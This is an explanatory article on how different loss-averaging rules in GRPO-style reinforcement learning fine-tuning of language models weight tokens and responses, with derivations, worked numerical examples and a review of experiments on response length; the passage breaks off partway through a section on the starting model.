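# How loss averaging in reinforcement learning fine-tuning shapes what language models learn to favour

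## What is loss aggregation, and where does it enter training?

Loss aggregation is the step in training a language model that combines the losses of many tokens into a single number. A loss is a quantity that training tries to make smaller. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. One update of a reasoning model can involve millions of tokens, but an optimiser can only reduce one number at a time, so the training program has to average the token losses, which it can do in more than one way.

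The choice arises in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, where a model that already writes fluent text learns from scores on its own attempts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes writing as a series of small decisions. The model takes in the prompt (the question or instruction) and whatever it has written so far, picks the next token from its vocabulary, and repeats this until it produces an end marker or reaches its token limit. One complete output is called a response. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A policy gradient method samples responses from the model, gives each one a score, called the reward, and then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in those responses.

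### Where the reward comes from

For several years the usual reward came from a learned model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this kind of training in three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preference data and fit a second model (the reward model) to it, then optimise the first model against the reward model's ratings. Those ratings only approximate what people want, and too much optimisation against them can exploit the reward model's errors.

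Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The check is typically an exact match with the known solution in mathematics, or the share of unit tests passed in programming (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, *Balanced Aggregation*, 2026). Liu and colleagues give 1 to a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 to any other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) use 1 and −1, and they rewrote their training problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can read without mistakes. For example, they changed a problem whose answer has the form (a + √b)/c so that the answer is a + b + c. The method needs tasks with checkable answers, which is one reason most published comparisons of averaging rules come from mathematical reasoning. Nearly all of these comparisons use small or mid-sized open models.

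A reward of this type does not depend on length, tone or expressed doubt, so a correct solution receives a 1 whether it is 300 tokens long or 9,000. Developers can change this by adding a separate term, as *DAPO* does with a penalty for responses that approach the length limit.

### One step of GRPO

Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the reward came from a trained reward model. Later projects kept GRPO but replaced the reward model with a checker.

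Each training step begins with a batch, which is the set of prompts and responses used for one update. The program samples several responses to each prompt, called a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which compared training recipes over more than 400,000 GPU-hours, used 48 prompts with 16 responses each, or 768 responses per update. With a limit of 14,336 generated tokens per response, one update could cover up to about 11 million tokens.

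The checker then scores every response. Take a group of four in which only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The program subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others. It divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, and gets 1.73 and −0.58. The results are the advantages, and they measure how much better or worse each response did than its siblings:

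$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, since the division cancels the change of scale. This division, called spread normalization, also affects how much each prompt counts, which is separate from how tokens are averaged. If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full.

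Now every token in a response receives that response's advantage. In the correct answer the token that begins the decisive step gets 1.73, and so does a stray comma. This is crude, but the checker delivered one verdict on the whole response and the program has nothing finer to go on. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards for individual reasoning steps, which give tokens different advantages. The simpler scheme with one reward per response is the one that matters here.)

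GRPO computes a loss for each token before combining them, using a formula adapted from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token with a second network, often about as large as the model being trained. GRPO avoids the second network by using the group mean as its baseline, but keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. Sampling is slow, so programs often make several updates from one set of responses, and after the first update the model no longer matches the one that wrote them. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for this mismatch. It is the probability of token $t$ of response $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. In an example from *DAPO*, a token with probability 0.01 and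 a positive advantage can rise to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Lambert points out that if the program makes just one update per set of responses, the ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

The loss of a single token is then

$$\ell_{i,t}=-\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the band. Most papers print the expression without the minus sign and speak of an objective to maximise. The two conventions amount to the same thing.

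What remains is to combine the token losses. Written for one prompt, with $T_i$ for the number of tokens in response $i$, the full objective in *DeepSeekMath* reads:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(-\ell_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

$\mathbb E$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, with a strength $\beta$ that *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04. The penalty is inside the sums, so the same averaging applies to it. Liu and colleagues, Khatri and colleagues and *DAPO* all omit the penalty when they train with a checker, and the formulas below omit it too.

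The fraction $1/T_i$ is the detail at issue. In code, the two averages in the objective fit on one line:

```
loss = ((token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)).mean()
```

Each row of `token_loss` holds the losses for one response. The mask contains a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for the padding that extends shorter rows to the length of the longest. The line adds up the losses in each row, divides by the number of real tokens in that row, and averages over the rows. The optimiser then works out how each of the model's parameters affects `loss` and shifts them all slightly to lower it before the next step begins.

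Nothing earlier in the training step requires that particular division. Huang and colleagues trace the importance of the averaging rule to a mismatch between the advantage, which is assigned to a whole response, and the loss, which is computed for each token. If each token had its own reward, there would be less room for the rule to matter. When one reward is spread over thousands of tokens, someone has to decide whether a longer response carries a larger share of the update.

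### Five averaging rules

Suppose a batch holds $P$ prompts with $G$ responses each. Response $i$ to prompt $p$ has $T_{p,i}$ tokens, and $\ell_{p,i,t}$ is the loss on its $t$-th token.

Sequence averaging is the original GRPO rule. It averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses:

$$L_{\text{seq}}=\frac1{PG}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_{p,i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{p,i}}\ell_{p,i,t}$$

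Every response counts equally, however long it is.

Token averaging over a group drops the inner average. It adds up all the token losses for one prompt and divides by the number of tokens in all the responses to that prompt:

$$L_{\text{group},p}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{p,i,t}}{\sum_{i}T_{p,i}}$$

The formula printed in *DAPO* weights every token in the group equally, so a 2,000-token response has twice the weight of a 1,000-token response to the same prompt. The formula covers only one prompt and doesn't specify how to combine results across prompts.

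Token averaging over a batch extends the same idea to everything in the update:

$$L_{\text{batch}}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{p,i,t}}{\sum_{p}\sum_{i}T_{p,i}}$$

Every token in the batch now counts equally, regardless of the prompt, so prompts that elicit longer responses have more weight in the update.

Prompt averaging prevents that by computing the group result for each prompt first and giving all the prompts the same share:

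$$L_{\text{prompt}}=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}L_{\text{group},p}$$

Every prompt counts equally, and so does every token within a prompt's group. Tokens that belong to different prompts generally do not.

Constant division comes from Liu and colleagues, who proposed it as part of a variant of GRPO that they named Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They replaced the actual length of each response with a fixed number $C$:

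$$L_{\text{const}}=\frac1{PG}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{p,i}}\ell_{p,i,t}$$

For $C$ they suggest the maximum number of tokens that the model may generate, and they say other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient. With a constant $C$, every token has the same weight in every batch. Under token averaging over a batch, tokens within one update also have equal weight, but that weight depends on how long the other responses in the update are. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so a comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO tests two changes at once.

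In Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training methods, the rules appear as near-identical lines of code. With the variable names used above, token averaging over a batch and constant division look like this:

```
loss = (token_loss * mask).sum() / mask.sum()
loss = ((token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / C).mean()
```

A reader skimming a training script could easily miss the difference, and the program would not crash or print a warning if someone swapped one line for another.

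The differences between these rules come entirely from responses of unequal length, which reasoning models often produce. If all the responses in a batch had the same length, sequence averaging, prompt averaging and token averaging over the batch would give identical results, and constant division would differ from them only by a scale factor. If the batch held a single prompt, prompt averaging and both kinds of token averaging would be the same rule.

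### One rule, several names

The literature has no standard names for these aggregation rules. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained to act over many turns in games and simulated shops, uses hyphenated labels such as seq-mean-token-mean, which means averaging over tokens, then over sequences. Other papers use terms such as "sample", "sequence" or "level". A dash in the table means that the source gives the rule no name of its own.

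| Rule | *DAPO* | Khatri and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lambert | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | sample-level | sample average | sequence aggregation | per-sequence normalization | seq-mean-token-mean |
| Token averaging, one group | token-level | – | token aggregation | – | – |
| Token averaging, whole batch | – | token average | – | per-token normalization | token-mean |
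| Prompt averaging | – | prompt average | – | – | – |
| Constant division | – | – | token aggregation | fixed-length normalization | seq-mean-token-sum-norm |

Some of these differences are harmless, but others can mislead, and *DAPO* is the worst case. Read literally, its formula is prompt averaging, because it divides by the tokens of one group and then takes an expectation over prompts. Khatri and colleagues use this reading in their comparison but describe the *DAPO* rule as token-level elsewhere in the same paper. Lambert and Wang and colleagues describe the *DAPO* rule as an average over all the tokens in the batch. Two teams that both report testing "the DAPO loss" may therefore have computed different losses.

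The name GRPO is also ambiguous. In their summary of methods, Wang and colleagues use it for a formula with token averaging and give the original sequence-averaged version a subscript, as if it were the variant. Huang and colleagues classify both Dr. GRPO and DAPO as token aggregation. This is fair within a group, where both methods weight tokens equally, but Dr. GRPO divides by a constant and DAPO divides by the group's token count, which varies. When a results table lists only "GRPO", readers have to check the formula or the code to learn how the loss was averaged. The code is the better guide where the two disagree.

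### What the reward leaves open

Whatever its name, an averaging rule comes down to a multiplier on each token's loss. Call this multiplier the token weight, $w_{i,t}$, and the sum of the multipliers over a whole response the response weight. Under sequence averaging, for instance, each token of a response has a weight of $1/(PG\,T_{p,i})$, and the response weight is always $1/(PG)$. In the simplest case, with one update per batch and no penalty term, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes) is

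$$\nabla L=-\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\text{token }t\text{ of response }i)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model assigns to the token, given everything before it, and the sum runs over all the responses in the batch.

Of the two factors in front, the advantage $\hat A_i$ comes from the checker's verdict, and the weight $w_{i,t}$ comes from the averaging rule. The advantage is positive for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one whenever a group contains both. The weights are positive under all five rules, so no rule can turn a penalty into an encouragement. But a rule can change how strongly training reinforces or penalises one response relative to another, based on their lengths, which the checker does not measure.

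## What does each averaging rule favour, in numbers?

This example uses one prompt with four responses. Two are correct, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, of 300 and 1,200 tokens, for a total of 2,000. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones.

The wrong responses in this example are on average three times as long as the correct ones (750 tokens against 250). Real gaps can be nearly as wide. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000, for both models tested. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, Liu and colleagues measured 8,206 characters for wrong responses and 4,965 for correct ones. These figures pool many questions,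 and hard questions probably produce both longer responses and more errors, as Liu and colleagues suspect. The gap among responses to a single prompt may therefore be smaller.

The two main rules give the following weights:

| Response | Advantage | Token weight, sequence averaging | Response weight, sequence averaging | Token weight, token averaging | Response weight, token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
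| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | 0.000625 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −1 | 0.00083 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | −1 | 0.00021 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.60 |

Sequence averaging gives a token in the shortest response twelve times the weight of a token in the longest, and it splits the total weight equally between correct and wrong answers. Token averaging over the group gives the wrong answers three quarters of the weight because they contain 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens, and the longest response alone accounts for 60% of the total.

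Suppose constant division uses $C$ = 2,000. Each token then has a weight of 1/(4 × 2,000), or 0.000125, and the response weights are 0.0125, 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.15. These are a quarter of the token-averaging weights, in the same proportions. When the batch contains more than one prompt, the rules can also differ in how they weight prompts. Suppose a second, easier prompt has four responses a tenth as long, totalling 200 tokens. Constant division and token averaging over the batch both give the first prompt ten times the total weight of the second, while prompt averaging gives the two prompts equal weight. If all responses double in length later in training, their total weight doubles under constant division but stays at 1 under token averaging.

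Lambert checks this arithmetic with a short script for two responses of 4 and 7 tokens that have equal advantages. Under sequence averaging, the gradient per token is 0.25 in the shorter response and 0.14 in the longer one. Under the other two rules, it is equal across responses. Lambert also warns about gradient accumulation, in which a program splits a batch into pieces that fit in memory and adds up their gradients. Suppose the program averages over tokens within each piece and then averages the pieces. If one piece holds the 100- and 300-token responses and the other holds the 400- and 1,200-token responses, each token has a weight of 0.00125 in the first piece and 0.00031 in the second. A token's weight then depends on which responses share its piece, even though the rule may be labelled "token average" in the code.

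### The gradient of expected reward

The usual aim of this kind of training is to raise expected reward, the average reward over all the responses that the model might write. That aim implies a particular set of weights, which Liu and colleagues derive in an appendix. For one prompt $q$, with $r(o)$ for the reward of response $o$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,r(o)$$

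The sum runs over every possible response. Changing the model's parameters $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the checker's verdicts, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_{o} r(o)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Sampling does not help yet either. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, the expression is not an average over responses drawn from the model. A standard identity fixes that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this gives

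$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(o)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

Now a program can sample some responses, compute the term in brackets for each and take the mean.

The sum over tokens enters at the next step. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

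Here $T$ is the length of the response and $o_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before token $t$. The gradient therefore multiplies the reward by a sum of token terms, without dividing that sum by $T$. Dividing by $T$ would replace the log-probability of the response with its average log-probability per token.

The last ingredient is the baseline $b$, the number that the program subtracts from each reward. It adds nothing on average if it does not depend on the response:

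$$\mathbb E\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=b\sum_o\nabla\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total cannot change. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without moving its average. With $G$ sampled responses, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which depends on the response being evaluated because it includes that response's reward. This is harmless because it changes only the overall scale of the differences between reward and baseline. In the example, a correct response has a reward of 1 and the group mean is 0.5, a difference of 0.5. Leaving the response out of its own baseline gives a mean of 1/3 and a difference of 2/3. For a wrong response, the two differences are −0.5 and −2/3. Leaving the response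 out multiplies the difference by 4/3 for all four responses, and by $G/(G-1)$ in general.

Constant division multiplies $\hat g$ by $1/C$, which changes only the step size, as changing the learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the parameters) would. Dividing by the actual length $T_i$ is not equivalent to changing the learning rate, because $T_i$ differs from response to response. The same is true of dividing by the standard deviation in spread normalization, which differs from prompt to prompt.

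The derivation also shows why the longest response's weight of 0.60 is not a bias towards length. Its 1,200 token terms add up to the log-probability of one response, and constant division gives that log-probability the same weight as the other three. Sequence averaging weights the four log-probabilities unequally because it divides each by its response's length. The resulting weights are in the proportions 60, 15, 20 and 5, in the order of the table.

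### Why wrong answers can grow longer

It would be convenient if dividing by length only made the steps smaller, but length is not a fixed property of the prompt. It depends on the tokens that the model happens to sample, and for this reason *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies training from a teacher model's feedback, cautions that a standard gradient identity does not automatically carry over to inverse-length weights. *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, works out what happens to the policy gradient instead. In the notation used here, the result is

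$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{r-b}{T}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{r}{T}\right]-b\,\nabla\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\right]$$

With the baseline held fixed, the right-hand side is the gradient of the average of $(r-b)/T$. Sequence averaging therefore follows the gradient of a different score, each response's advantage divided by its length. In the example, these scores are +0.01 and +0.0025 for the correct responses, and −0.0033 and −0.00083 for the wrong ones. The checker gave both wrong answers 0, but the 1,200-token answer now scores higher than the 300-token one.

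This lengthens wrong answers even though both scores are negative and training pushes down every wrong answer it samples. Probabilities are relative, so if training pushes the short wrong answer down harder than the long one, the long one makes up a larger share of the wrong answers that remain.

Suppose a toy model can give only these four responses, each with a probability of 25%, and has one adjustable number for each. A softmax, the standard formula for the purpose, turns these numbers into probabilities. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) supports this simplification, arguing that when one reward covers a whole response, training amounts to choosing among complete responses. The average gradient moves each response's number in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and the mean score. The table shows the result of one step under sequence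 averaging, with a step size of 80, and one under constant division, with the step size chosen to give the same total share of correct responses, 54%.

| Response | Before | After, sequence averaging | After, constant division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 25% | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 25% | 25.1% | 27.1% |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 25% | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 25% | 23.5% | 22.9% |

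Both wrong answers lose probability under both rules. Under sequence averaging, the long one loses less, so the average length of a wrong answer rises from 750 tokens to 761. Under constant division, both lose the same proportion of their probability, so the average stays at 750. The overall average length drops from 500 tokens to about 480 in both cases, because correct answers are shorter and become more common. The difference between the rules is therefore visible only when the lengths of correct and wrong answers are plotted separately.

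Training cannot adjust each response independently, because a model's habits, such as rechecking a step or repeating a phrase, appear in many responses. The token weights determine how hard training discourages these habits. *DAPO* argues that very long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words, and that sequence averaging penalises those tokens too weakly. In the example, sequence averaging gives a pointless repetition a penalty of 0.00083 per token in the 300-token wrong answer and 0.00021 in the 1,200-token one, so a habit that lengthens wrong answers also weakens its own penalty. Under token averaging, the penalty is 0.0005 per token in both answers.

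DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that some of this growth, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning skills such as self-reflection, may come from the division by length. Samineni and colleagues go further and call the even spread of credit over tokens, combined with length scaling, the main cause. The arithmetic gives the direction of the pressure on wrong answers, but only training runs can measure how much of the growth it accounts for.

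### Brevity in correct answers

For correct answers, the same division instead favours shorter ones. The 100-token solution has a score of 0.01 and the 400-token solution 0.0025, so training raises the short one's probability more. In the toy model, the short solution gains about four percentage points and the long one almost nothing, which lowers the average length of a correct answer from 250 tokens to 239.

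This preference causes problems when good answers have to be long, though it may look like a benefit in mathematics, where a short correct solution is as correct as a long one and takes less compute to produce. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A successful response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that gives up early may be a tenth as long. If both have equal advantages, sequence averaging makes each token in the short response count about ten times as much, because the gradient per token is inversely proportional to response length. The developers concluded that this would push the model towards reporting too few objects, and they used constant division instead. *DAPO* raises a similar concern that sequence averaging hinders a model from learning useful reasoning patterns in long, high-quality solutions.

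It is less clear which is stronger, the push towards longer wrong answers or the push towards shorter correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that this depends on difficulty. Most responses to hard training problems are wrong, so the net push is towards longer responses until the model can solve most of those problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also links low accuracy to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones, but adds that the effect is modest because the two sides of a GRPO step are generally balanced.

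The arithmetic supports the second view. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so under sequence averaging correct and incorrect responses have equal total weight at any success rate. In the earlier group with one correct response in four, the single advantage of 1.73 offsets the three of −0.58, apart from rounding. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* predicts a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per response, where correct responses come to dominate the gradient and responses tend to keep getting shorter.

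Sequence averaging spreads the penalty on long wrong answers thinly because it divides by response length, a step that Dr. GRPO removed. Under token averaging, a wrong token in the example has a weight of 0.0005 whether its response has 300 tokens or 1,200. This contradicts *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, which attributes the thin penalty to token averaging and recommends sequence averaging as the cure. Switching to sequence averaging might still shorten responses in a particular run, but for some other reason.

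### What "unbiased" means

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repeated samples equals the quantity it is meant to estimate. Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased in this sense. Dividing by a constant and subtracting the mean reward gives, on average, the gradient of expected reward, up to a constant factor. The match is exact only for the plain policy gradient, without clipping or multiple updates from one set of responses.

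Token averaging keeps the right proportions among the responses it averages together, but it divides by a token count that depends on the sample. In a group of four, one very long response can shrink the weight of the other three. In a batch of several hundred responses, the token count varies much less from one sample to the next, so token averaging behaves like division by a slowly changing constant.

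*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) examines training with one response per prompt. Without length weights, any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. Length weights bias the gradient and make the direction of the update depend on the baseline. Even a baseline that predicts the reward accurately does not guarantee that this direction agrees with the true gradient. If the two conflict, a small step lowers expected reward.

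*TSBPO* gives a case in which the undivided gradient is zero on average and the length-divided one is not. In a simple example, every response earns 0 and has either one token or two, so no change to the model can raise the reward. Yet with a fixed positive baseline $b$, the length-divided gradient equals $b/2$ times the gradient of the probability of writing two tokens, so it only pushes the model towards longer responses. GRPO avoids this extreme, since its baseline would also be 0 when every response earns 0. Sequence averaging can still work in practice without the guarantee. In the toy model, it raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 54%.

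An unbiased estimate is also not necessarily the best one, because each update uses a finite sample, and an estimate that is right on average can be far off on a single update. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, argue that the noise in a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, because each token adds some randomness. They tested this on one mathematics question by sampling 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, and measuring how far each response's gradient was from the average. The deviations grew roughly in line with length.

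This gives the noise of each rule relative to the size of its gradient, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}$ for sequence averaging and to $\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}/G$ for both token averaging and constant division. In the four-response example, the values are 7.7 and 11.2. The unbiased rule is about 44% noisier, and by the same formulas it would need roughly twice as many responses to reach the same precision. The result assumes that token gradients are uncorrelated and that responses are independent, so the exact figure is unreliable. The direction is plausible because sequence averaging gives less weight to the longest responses, which are also the noisiest.

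He and colleagues use "unbiased" more loosely than Liu and colleagues do. Their calculation treats response lengths as fixed, and dividing by length then affects only the size of the average update, which shrinks as responses grow. The *TSBPO* identity shows that the direction changes too, because length depends on what the model writes. At its least noisy setting, the rule that He and colleagues propose weights each response's log-probability in proportion to $1/T_i$, then rescales the weights so that their total stays constant as lengths change. Within a group, the proportions are the same 60, 15, 20 and 5 as under sequence averaging, so the rule still ranks a long wrong answer above a short one.

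Response length can still affect training when the gradient is unbiased. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that when training sums the token terms, longer responses tend to produce larger gradients and have more influence on the update. This makes training sensitive to swings in length, though it does not necessarily encourage long outputs. Expected reward can also favour a particular length, and the unbiased gradient passes on that preference without adding another. In the toy model, constant division shortened the average response because the correct answers were shorter, and it would have lengthened the average if they had been longer.

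An unbiased rule is also only as good as the reward. If the checker gives a 1 to both a 100-token solution and a 400-token one, the rule won't favour the shorter one, even if the developer prefers it. Sequence averaging does favour the shorter of two correct answers, but it also favours the longer of two wrong ones.

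## Does dividing by response length produce long wrong answers?

Dividing by response length probably does produce long wrong answers in small base models, which are trained only to continue text, though few published experiments change only the division. In the best-known test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions from MATH. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO during training and then on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024 and AMC, which come from American school competitions.

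Responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to improve more slowly, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited further growth. On the five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. The arithmetic predicts these differences in length.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which starts out much weaker at mathematics. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model, so they first gave it more pretraining on mathematical text. Accuracy and response length then rose together under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

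DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero, which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes, described the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Liu and colleagues object that the same two curves appear on Llama, where part of the growth came from the loss but someone could easily mistake it for the emergence of long reasoning. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's output contained self-reflection more often, but this did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

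Models trained with Dr. GRPO also produced longer responses while their reward was rising, so the biases that Dr. GRPO removes can explain only part of the growth in length.

These runs also don't show which of Dr. GRPO's two changes mattered. Dropping the division by the standard deviation could plausibly shorten responses too. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.5 when half are, so dividing by it raises the harder prompt's weight about 1.5 times as much. Hard prompts tend to draw long responses, so removing this division may limit length even if the token averaging stays the same.

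*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests the two changes one at a time, using a model with about a billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 80 steps, the full Dr. GRPO variant reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs with different random seeds, against 52.6% for a standard run. That gap is about the size of the difference between seeds, so a large short-term effect on accuracy is unlikely. The question about length remains open, because accuracy doesn't measure how long the wrong answers are.

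### Training with and without wrong answers

If the division lengthens wrong answers by penalising the long ones too lightly, a model that never trains on wrong answers should not show the effect. Samineni and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with two simpler methods that use fixed weights in place of advantages. One of the simpler methods raised the probability of correct responses and lowered that of wrong ones, and the other used only correct responses.

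With GRPO and the method trained on both correct and wrong responses, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened only slightly. With the method trained only on correct responses, correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length throughout. Samineni and colleagues conclude that training on wrong responses causes the growth because of how the loss spreads their penalty over tokens.

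The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because it varies which responses enter the training but keeps the averaging rule fixed. Comparing wrong answers over time is also a problem. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes come from harder puzzles, which probably draw longer attempts. On Countdown, GRPO ended at 71% accuracy and the method that used both correct and wrong responses at 66%, but the method that used only correct responses reached 54%. That last method therefore failed on more of the easier puzzles, which alone could have kept its wrong answers short.

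A check by Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, points to a further cause. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from a larger one, either on correct responses only or on wrong responses only. They did this with standard GRPO and again with the unbiased variant from Liu and colleagues. Then they tested each model with its usual limit of 32,768 tokens and with a limit of 8,192. The points lost under the shorter limit give a rough idea of how much each model had come to rely on long output:

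| Training | AIME 2024, standard GRPO | AIME 2024, length bias removed | AMC 2023, standard GRPO | AMC 2023, length bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses only | 5.26 | 4.90 | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| Correct responses only | 3.75 | 3.70 | 2.41 | 2.56 |

Models trained on wrong responses lost more points under the shorter limit in every case. Without length division, the difference fell from 1.5 points to 1.2 on AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC. Since it didn't disappear, length division doesn't seem to be the whole reason for it. The reduction may also be noise, because when Mu and colleagues repeated an AIME evaluation of a similar model four times, averaging 64 runs each time, the results differed by up to 0.8 points. The measure is indirect, since a shorter limit lowers the score only by cutting off responses that would have been correct. Still, it suggests that training a model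 to make wrong answers less likely makes it rely more on long output, even when the loss doesn't divide by length.

Accuracy barely differed between the two versions of GRPO. With wrong responses only, for example, the AIME score was 34.95% with the length bias and 33.18% without it.

*R²PO* (2026), which proposes using separate policies for sampling and for final answers, reports response lengths on the first 100 test questions of GSM8K. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. Wrong answers did get longer, as expected if dividing by length has this effect, but only by 5%, and a few long failures could move the average that much in a sample this small.

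### Why the starting model matters

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of dividing by response length. It compares sequence averaging with token averaging and keeps spread normalization in both. The paper writes the token-averaging formula over one group. Each batch of 64 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, was used for a single update, so the model being updated was nominally the one that wrote the responses. This is close to the simple case in which the arithmetic of the averaging rules holds exactly.

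They trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no prior training in long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the distilled model that Mu and colleagues also used. To follow right and wrong answers separately, they tracked a number that they call length bias, which is the length gap divided by the average length:

$$\text{length bias}=\frac{\bar T_{\text{correct}}-\bar T_{\text{wrong}}}{\bar T_{\text{all}}}$$

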